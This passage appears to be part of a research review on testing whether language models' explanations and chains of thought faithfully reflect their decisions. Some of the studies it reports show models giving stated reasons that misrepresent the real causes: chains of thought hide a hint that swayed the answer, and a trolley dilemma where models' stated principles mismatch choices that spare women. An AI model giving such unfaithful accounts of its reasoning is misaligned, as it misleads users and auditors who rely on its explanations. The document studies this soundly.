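A more basic limit is that participants rated the explanations but did not have to use them. Pal and colleagues say they asked for ratings because many participants lacked the expertise to do the calculations. The study therefore measured plausibility. People liked GPT-OSS-20B's explanations least, but these led model readers to the right answer at least as often as any other single model's (39% on average, against 38% for DAPO-Qwen-32B's, which people rated much higher). The researchers had set GPT-OSS-20B to low reasoning effort because it scored best that way, and its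 explanations may have been too brief for people but still contained what a model needs.

### Training a model to get answers right

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a problem many times and making the attempts that earned a reward more likely. Pal and colleagues used it to train two small models on MedCalc-Bench, then gave the models' reasoning to the same five readers.

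| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| The same, after | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, after | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

After training, every measure improved for the Llama model. For the DeepSeek model, consistency more than tripled, meaning that the readers agreed with one another far more, but their accuracy did not change. It was no higher than the 0.29 they averaged with no reasoning to read.

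Some of the new agreement may still have been on right answers. Suppose five readers each solve 30 problems out of 100, but different ones, so few pairs agree on a right answer. If an explanation then leads them all to solve the same 30, many more pairs agree on right answers, though nobody's accuracy has changed. But by the same reasoning as before, at most 0.29 of the final 0.39 can be agreement on right answers, so at least 0.10 was agreement on wrong ones. For the Llama model, that minimum is only 0.02.

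Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are separable, and suggest that developers might train for both. Two models are too few to show how often one occurs without the other.

### Does the text still give the answer away?

Everything so far depends on how well o4-mini removed the answers. Its instructions were to delete any sentence that directly states the "final answer, solution, result, or conclusion" and to keep every sentence that offers guidance. Consider how it might treat this explanation of the kidney calculation:

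1. (140 − 60) × 72 = 5,760.
2. 72 × 1.0 = 72.
3. 5,760 / 72 = 80.
4. The creatinine clearance is 80 mL/min.

The last sentence must be removed. The third is both a step in the working and a statement of the result, and the instructions don't specify which matters more. The reader can copy 80 from it if it is kept, and still has only one division left to do if it is removed. Chains of thought also often repeat themselves, so the 80 might remain in a remark such as "80 is within the normal range". Pal and colleagues print the instructions but don't report how often answers were left in.

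Nemotron, the smallest reader, got 39% right with GPT-OSS-20B's full explanations and 26% after the stated answers were deleted. It also lost seven points each with the explanations from QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, so it had probably been copying some of the stated answers. The larger readers mostly did about as well either way, with DAPO-Qwen-32B rising from 39% to 44% on GPT-OSS-20B's explanations after the deletion. They may have finished the calculation themselves or found the last computed value still in the text, and the figures fit both possibilities.

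Deleting the stated answers from Nemotron's text raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 22% to 30%. A stated wrong answer seems to lower accuracy more than the wrong steps alone.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested for this kind of leak more directly. They divided each model's reasoning into ten parts and gave other models the first part, then the first two, and so on, to see when these readers first got the answer right. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the text already contained the answer in 94.5% of cases by the time readers who had to answer at once got it right.

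Other problems gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared, probably because readers often knew it already. On ZebraLogic, which asks for a grid of facts (such as who lives in which house), 40.1% came before the complete solution appeared, but readers had seen an average of 82.8% of its components by the time they succeeded.

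The kidney calculation is like AIME in that it ends in a single number. It is also a little like MMLU-Pro, because a reader who knows the formula can work out the answer from the patient note. A leak could therefore explain much, but not all, of the agreement on MedCalc-Bench. The readers in Pal and colleagues' experiment may also have been able to do some working in their replies, unlike readers who had to answer at once.

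When Cheng and colleagues let the readers continue the reasoning before they answered, 88.11% of first successes on AIME came before the answer had appeared. They examined 494 texts that had helped readers solve a problem they couldn't solve alone, before the answer appeared. About half supplied a useful approach, such as a way to break the problem into cases, and almost all the rest supplied intermediate results. A language model sorted the texts, and its labels matched the researchers' judgement in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. An unfinished explanation can evidently guide a reader without stating the conclusion. A stricter version of Pal and colleagues' test would cut every explanation off before its last calculation, so that the reader of the kidney example would see 5,760 but not 80.

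Agreement among readers may be a sign that the answer has leaked. Cheng and colleagues looked for the point at which four readers, made to answer immediately, all gave the same answer on AIME. In 66.89% of cases, the text already contained the right answer. This rose to 91.67% when the readers had to agree for two steps in a row.

### Could shared habits explain the agreement?

Four of the five models are related, so the five are not independent readers. Three belong to Alibaba's Qwen family of models or have Qwen in their names. The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, is a fine-tuned version of another Qwen model, according to its model card, *OpenThinker-7B*. Only GPT-OSS-20B is unrelated to the others, so six of the ten pairs consist of two related models.

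A model's explanation tends to work best for readers from the same model family. *CoT-X* (2025) tested compressed reasoning on Japanese medical licensing questions, using all 64 pairings of eight models as author and reader. Reasoning transferred most reliably within a family but remained useful across families. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) likewise found that performance dropped when a model from a different family continued a half-finished chain of thought.

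Models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company, but more accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, although three different companies built them. Using models from several developers would therefore help less than one might hope.

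These habits can't explain the main result on their own, because the same five models had them without a shared explanation, and their consistency was then only 25%. Explanations also made a large difference between models from different families. GPT-OSS-20B did worse when given Nemotron's text, and OpenThinker-7B did better when given GPT-OSS-20B's.

Models may still fill the gaps in an explanation the same way because they share habits, so their agreement is limited evidence about other readers. Pal and colleagues concede that their method could fail as a stand-in for tests with people if models share a bias towards a particular explanation. Suppose an explanation of the kidney calculation never mentions the unit for creatinine. Five models that have seen the formula thousands of times will probably all assume milligrams per decilitre and answer 80, which gives a consistency of 100%. The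 patient whose lab report gives 88 micromoles per litre will follow the same text, enter 88 and get 0.9.

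## Predicting the explained model: a fourth standard

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, readers had to solve the author's problem themselves. Another kind of test is to change the problem and ask readers to predict the explained model's new answer. Simulatability is how well readers can make such predictions with the help of an explanation.

The right prediction is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong. Take the model that misread the man's age as 65 and put his creatinine clearance at 75 mL/min. Suppose his note now gives his weight as 90 kg instead of 72. With his correct age, the formula gives 100 mL/min. But a reader who knows from the explanation that the model used 65 will predict (75 × 90) / (72 × 1.0) = 93.75 mL/min, which is the right prediction if the model misreads the age again.

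### Why prediction might reveal faithfulness

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed testing explanations by having people predict a model's output. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations, which separates what the explanation adds from what people could have guessed without it. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to language models' explanations of their own answers in 2023, and asked for predictions on counterfactuals (changed versions of the original question).

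The case for using prediction to test faithfulness is that we can check what a claim about the causes of a model's answer implies, even though we can't observe those causes directly. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is mainly the patient's age, a much younger patient with the same symptoms should often get a different answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* states the general principle that reading a faithful explanation should make people better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This fits Barez and colleagues' view that a chain of thought has to work as a simplified causal model.

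The test needs a reader to work out what an explanation implies for a new case, which makes it less direct than deleting words or planting a hint. A reader who already predicts the model perfectly can't improve, however faithful the explanation is. A reader may also need a fact about the model that the explanation doesn't give. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be entirely faithful, but the reader still has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

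Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights that improve users' decisions is less of a problem for this standard. Highlights that show only whether the model is right would do little to help a user predict what it would do with a different film review.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 changed cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers and explained its answers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, according to 1994 census data. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records converted into sentences, and the other contained dilemmas for a self-driving car.

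The researchers got a changed case from a table by looking for another record that differed from the first in at most two features. They preferred this to making up changes because editing a single feature can create an impossible person. An earlier method, for example, had produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

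Five models acted as readers, and four of them were also among the 18 that explained themselves. Each predictor saw the original case, the explained model's answer and the changed case, and predicted the answer to the changed case. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The main measure, normalised gain, compares the two:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

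If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means they make 30% fewer errors. The same nine-point improvement from a starting accuracy of 90% would give a gain of 0.90, because errors would fall from 10% to 1%. The measure reflects only the net change in errors. Out of 100 predictions, explanations might correct 15 of the 30 errors and introduce 6 new ones, which also gives a gain of 0.30.

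On average, every model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models did worst, but size mattered little among the rest, and Gemma 3 4B did better than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (both 28%). The differences between datasets were larger. The average gain was 43% on the diabetes dataset but only 6% on the self-driving car dataset, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

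Much of the improvement came from predictors making fewer false predictions that the answer would change. In cases where the explained model kept its old answer, gpt-oss-20b predicted a new one 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. Predictors that were more accurate without explanations also gained less from them. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 0.34, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 0.23, although Gemini made predictions for only about a sixth as many cases.

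The researchers then checked whether it matters that the explanation comes from the model it explains. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same original answer.

| Family of the explained model | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
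| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One case shows where the advantage comes from. A woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree has a low-paid, entry-level sales job and has been at the company for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet gave her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the changed case, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer to the changed case when they had that model's own explanation, but not when they had the other model's.

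The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is consistent across model families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

### When every predictor is wrong

In 5.8% to 15.1% of changed cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading". The label is a little too strong, because all five might also have been wrong without the explanation. The count also includes cases where the explained model was inconsistent. Even someone who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%.

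But some of the cases are hard to excuse. In one dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. It can go straight into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that the car shouldn't be deliberately redirected into pedestrians and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, though it had explained the first by a principle of not taking active measures that harm others.

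Anyone who believed these explanations would have predicted that the car would go straight both times. But both models spared the women both times, and neither gave sex as a reason. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but the stated principle didn't determine the second answer.

Models seem to have more trouble describing how they weigh the ordinary features of a task than how they weigh sex, race or age. In the income data, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation 1.6 times as likely, whereas changing their sex, race or age made it no more likely. These data don't support inferring from the case above that models explain themselves worst when they have a bias to hide.

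### Behaviour found in the wild

A list of a dozen features is a convenient thing to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead at surprising things that models do with ordinary prompts. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
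2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The same investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses to each version and records how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two operations give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, 1 of 30 responses contained it.

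Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time when the names were "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits. Removing the rest of the script made no difference. Even with a comment explaining what max and min do in the function, the error rate was still 73%. The names caused the errors, which would be hard to guess from a response that works through the arithmetic correctly and then states the wrong range.

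Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured results, not against the investigator's explanation, which may miss a cause. Each test item describes an edit and claims that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims).

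They first used these items to evaluate three tools that read a network's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, each with a short label. A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim about Gemma was true, either unaided or with up to five queries to one of the tools. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

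| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools' output did change some predictions, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong.

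In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations made a prediction worse because they left out the cause of the behaviour. A user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video site, set for themselves, but named no channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. When the investigator changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. But the descriptions of Gemma's activations at the point of the lookup were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor had leaned towards the right answer without the descriptions, but with them it decided that the default setting didn't matter.

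The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The prose descriptions included that causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change Gemma's behaviour. So an engineer may have an accurate list of what a network represents and still not know which item produced the answer. Similar tools have helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt that the predictor can already see.

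Models' own explanations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave the answers to five predictors, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations provided no improvement over reading the conversation alone. (These models had no special training in explaining themselves, which changes the results.)

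### Tables of features and open-ended prompts

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations gave a normalised gain of 29% on the tables and none on behaviour in the wild, so the choice of model can't be the whole reason for the conflict. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without a chain of thought, which might have reduced the gain. But the Gemma 3 models had no chain of thought in the study of tables either, and their explanations were among the most helpful. Strong predictors can't be the reason either, because the explanations didn't help the weak ones.

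Karvonen and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences between the tasks. In a table, every possible cause has a name and appears in the question. The explanation "mainly her short time at the company" picks out one item from about ten, and the changed case differs in one or two of the same items. A long conversation has no such list, so the model has to identify the cause before it can report it. The cause may be a parameter name, a stray default setting or the order of some options.

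CHIVE's cases are also harder because it selects behaviour that the investigator found surprising. This leaves out most occasions when a model does something for an obvious reason and says so. The explanations might look better on a random sample of conversations.

The baselines also differ. Before they saw the explanation, predictors in the study of tables had only a one-word answer, while those in the study of conversations had the model's full response, which often includes some of its reasons. An explanation that gives only those reasons would count as helpful in the first study but useless in the second. Hiding the response from predictors in the second study would show how much this difference affects the results.

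The two results apply to different users. A regulator examining a lender's decisions works from a form with a fixed set of fields, much like the tables, and can expect some help from a model's explanations. An engineer who wants to know why a chatbot did something odd has a harder problem, and this evidence suggests that asking the chatbot helps little.

### People as predictors

All the predictors so far were models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also gave the task to 28 people. The participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. The original questions came from StrategyQA, where questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop depend on unstated facts. The follow-ups were produced by seven methods. Some methods replaced a word or a quantifier,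 so that "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?". Others reversed an assumption or used a language model to generate the follow-up.

People predicted GPT-4 correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is a normalised gain of about 5% (0.020 / 0.386), or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The explanations raised people's confidence substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, though part of that increase may come from having already considered each question once before seeing the explanation.

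The participants' notes suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that applies directly to the follow-up. One participant read about a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and worked out from this what GPT-4 would say about lunch being guaranteed. Participants did badly when an explanation was persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up. One explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation turning a right prediction into a wrong one.

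The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy more than the explanation did. With no explanation, people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time when only a quantifier had changed, often because they assumed GPT-4 would give the same answer again. They were right only 36% of the time when the follow-up reversed an assumption. A researcher could therefore get a high or low score for the same explanations by choosing different questions.

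Model predictors gained much more than people did. Averaged over all the models and types of follow-up, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. If declining to guess counted as an error, some of this gain may have come from the predictors answering more often rather than predicting better. They could apparently decline, since Hong and Roth report how often they guessed. On follow-ups that added background facts, the weaker predictor scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than tossing a coin.

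The model predictor agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of predictions, and chance agreement would be 50%. So the gains of 11% to 37% in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are weak evidence about how much the same explanations would help a person.

### Learning the task instead of the model

An explanation may help a reader predict a model by teaching the reader how to do the task. Suppose a reader has never heard of the Cockcroft-Gault formula. The model that copied 80 from a colleague's remark explains its answer to this reader with a flawless calculation. In the changed case, there is no remark and the man weighs 90 kg. The reader applies the formula and predicts 100. The model has nothing to copy, so it also applies the formula and answers 100. The explanation improved the prediction but was unfaithful, because the model didn't use the formula to get its original 80.

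Changing the colleague's remark alone to 90 would expose the unfaithful explanation, because the reader would predict 80 and the model would copy 90. A simulatability test can detect an unfaithful explanation only if it changes the cause that the explanation left out, and a researcher who doesn't suspect that cause may never change it.

Using one model's explanation to predict another model's answers can help estimate how much of the explanation's help comes from information about the task. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares different types of explanation. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage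 points each type of explanation added to the rate of exact matches with the answers of Llama-3-8B, one of the three models.

| Explanation of Llama's first answer | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 |
| An influential sentence and its most influential words | 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation written by Llama | 3.2 |
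| Influential text, reworded by another model to read better | 1.7 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 |

A program found the influential text by altering the passage and recording the effect on the answer. Single words without their context were useless to the predictor, and more fluent wording didn't help.

The chain of thought's large lead is specific to this experiment. Their January study found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, and in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long. Here the two questions share a passage, so reasoning about the first can come close to answering the second. For example, one follow-up asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its chain of thought, the model had noted that the passage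 mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction from 1890 to no answer. But the note is about the passage, so it would help predict the answer of any model that reads carefully.

The transfer test confirms that much of the help is of this kind. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth infer that the text mostly carries information about the task, plus something specific to Llama.

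Even the gap of 5.8 points may overstate how much of the benefit is specific to Llama, because the other models may be harder to predict whatever the explanation. Mistral-7B's own chains of thought added 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's added 22.3, an average of 20.3. By that comparison, Llama's text was about 90% as useful for predicting these models as their own text was. Similarly, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the normalised gain that a model's own explanations did.

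However, information that transfers between models isn't always information about the right answer. On the tables of patients, employees and earners, the models matched the recorded outcomes only 39% to 68% of the time on average, so a predictor who learned the truth about heart disease would often have been wrong about what a model would say. Predictors seem to have learned from other models' explanations how language models tend to judge such cases. That is knowledge about the explained model, even though it applies to other models too, and a model can be faithful when it gives the same reasons that any other model would.

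The objection therefore shows that a gain in prediction is weak evidence of faithfulness, not that the explanations were unfaithful. If a model's own explanation improves predictions more than another model's does, that is better evidence, because a lesson about the task would help equally whoever wrote it. But this comparison is too strict for a model that reasons like its peers, since their explanations will describe it well too. Someone who only needs to know what a system will do next can use whichever explanation predicts best, but an auditor who wants to know why it turned down a particular applicant needs a faithful one.

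## Why tests of faithfulness disagree, and whether purpose can decide between them

An auditor who wants a faithful explanation has to choose a test of faithfulness. That choice can decide which explanation ranks higher, because two standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders even when both are applied correctly.

Suppose a film review consists of the words "dreadful", "awful" and "long", and a model gives it a probability of 0.95 of being negative. Deleting words changes the probability as follows:

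| Words left in the review | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 |
| "Long" and one of the other two | 0.95 |
| "Dreadful", "awful" or both, without "long" | 0.90 |
| Only "long" | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when only the cited words remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls without them.

| Words cited | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
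|---|---|---|
| "Dreadful" | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "Long" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| "Dreadful" and "awful" | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| "Dreadful" and "long" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

"Dreadful" is a better explanation than "long" by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness, even though a model that sees only "long" does no better than guessing. "Dreadful" scores 0 on comprehensiveness because the model can rely on "awful" when "dreadful" is removed. The tests still disagree when the explanation cites two words, since "dreadful" and "awful" together score highest on comprehensiveness but slightly below "dreadful" and "long" on sufficiency.

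Collecting more data wouldn't help, because both scores are accurate. "Dreadful" is enough for a confident prediction, and deleting it changes nothing.

### Three choices in every test

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega trace such conflicts to three choices. Whoever designs a test has to decide which comparisons to make, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments. For an explanation e of the model's output on an input x, they write

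Faith(e; x, s) = A [ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here, s is the model's score for the output, such as the probability of "negative". Each ω is a comparison between x and a changed input x′, and ν determines how often the test makes each comparison. The rule ℓ turns the scores s(x) and s(x′) into an assessment, and A combines the assessments, usually by averaging. A larger result means a more faithful explanation.

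Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each make one comparison. The assessment is s(x) − s(x′) for comprehensiveness and s(x′) − s(x) for sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests in this form, including these:

| Test | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the test combines results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Delete the cited words | The score falls | Only one comparison |
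| Sufficiency | Keep only the cited words | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
| Infidelity | Change the input at random | The explanation predicted the change in score | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Features rated as important cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Insertion | Restore the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image | The score recovers early | Average over the steps |

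Even a single test can give opposite results if its comparisons change. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each word a number, and checks whether the numbers for deleted words add up to the resulting fall in the score. If the test deletes one word at a time, the numbers that fit perfectly are 0 for "dreadful", 0 for "awful" and 0.05 for "long". If it deletes two at a time, they are 0.225, 0.225 and −0.175. "Long" changes from the only word that matters to one that counts against a negative verdict.

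Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests of faithfulness might disagree. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. The tests might measure the same quantity imperfectly. Or people might share a concept that leaves the details open. Shanklin and colleagues defend the third answer. Every test they rewrite checks whether a claim about the model's behaviour is accurate, so the concept is shared. But each test defines a different quantity, so the differences aren't measurement error.

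Shanklin and colleagues also argue that an explanation of this kind doesn't specify exactly what it claims. "Because of the word 'dreadful'" can mean that the word was enough for the prediction or that the prediction depended on it. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate, but someone has to decide what the claim is, which they would do based on the explanation's purpose.

This is convincing for tests that delete or replace parts of the input. But Shanklin and colleagues' framework admits only tests that compare the model's scores on two inputs, so it partly assumes that the tests share a concept of faithfulness. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation passed through it has a competing concept, and the framework excludes the tests they would want. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly.

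### Is an unmentioned hint a falsehood or a gap?

A similar dispute concerns chains of thought. If a hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the usual hint test counts the text as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the text may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so an account of it in sentences has to leave things out.

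The first experiment reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered multi-step reasoning questions with a hint, which was attributed to a Stanford professor, placed in a metadata tag or given by black squares next to the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time, for every combination of model, dataset and hint.

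Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to these failures. One replaces the chain of thought with three dots, and the chain of thought passes if the answer changes. The other, FUR, makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and the chain of thought passes if unlearning any step changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought.

Many of the texts passed. In the test with dots, the pass rate was above 20% in many settings and reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. In the unlearning test, at least half of that model's testable chains of thought passed for every dataset and hint. Gemma-3-4b showed the opposite pattern, with more of its texts passing the test with dots and fewer passing the unlearning test, so these two tests don't agree either.

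These passes are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they may seem, since a text can affect an answer without reporting what caused that answer. FUR is also lenient, because a whole text passes if just one of its steps is relevant.

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava let each model try again. If the model left out the hint only to save space, some of its other attempts should mention it. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k responses drawn from these n mentions it is

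faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over questions. If 2 of 20 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@10 is about 0.76.

With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4b's score approached 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata tag or the black squares as the hint, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three hints.

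The best reply is that faithful@k gives a model credit for rare disclosures. Zaman and Srivastava raise this worry and answer that if the model were faithful only at random, the score wouldn't rise steadily with k, and the curves would have similar shapes for all hints. But the formula guarantees a rise whenever any response mentions the hint. A model that mentions it 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, reaches 0.89 at k = 16, and one that mentions it 0.1% of the time reaches only 0.016, which looks flat on a graph. Different rates of disclosure can therefore explain both the rising curve and the flat one.

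The flat curves are also evidence against the defence. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if an omission were genuine unfaithfulness, more attempts wouldn't help, and for two of the three hints, more attempts didn't help the small models. Besides, a user normally sees only one response, so they aren't better informed if the model would have mentioned the hint in another.

The judge model also measured mentions inaccurately. Only 36% of those it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The results of the dots and unlearning tests held up when Zaman and Srivastava used only texts that contained none of the hint's words. That check doesn't rule out the judge's errors in faithful@k, where a single false report among 16 responses counts as a success.

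Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.10 without a hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain of thought raises this to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but inserting the chain of thought the model wrote with the hint present raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, an effect through the text of 0.30. In the experiment, the professor's hint had a measurable effect through the text for all three small models on every dataset, even though the text contained no mention of it. With the metadata tag, the direct effect was generally larger.

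So the text was often more than decoration added after the decision, but it still hid the professor's influence from the reader.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail when an observer could reproduce the prediction from it. A confident argument for B meets this standard, but its reader would also expect B if the hint were removed, and would be wrong. For an auditor checking whether outside opinions sway the model, omitting the hint's influence is as harmful as stating a falsehood. The omission matters much less to someone who wants to know which facts the model combined after the hint pointed it towards B.

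The two sides give similar practical advice. Zaman and Srivastava recommend using other tests alongside hint tests and don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues want researchers to verify chains of thought before relying on them as explanations, but still use them for communication and monitoring.

### Rival explanations of the same network

Examining a network's internals can produce more than one answer. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe how Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. analysed the same algorithmic task. Each group gave a seemingly valid account of the same model, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

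This conflict is more serious than the one over the film review. In the review, "'dreadful' is enough" and "deleting 'dreadful' changes nothing" are both true, but two incompatible mechanisms can't both be complete and correct.

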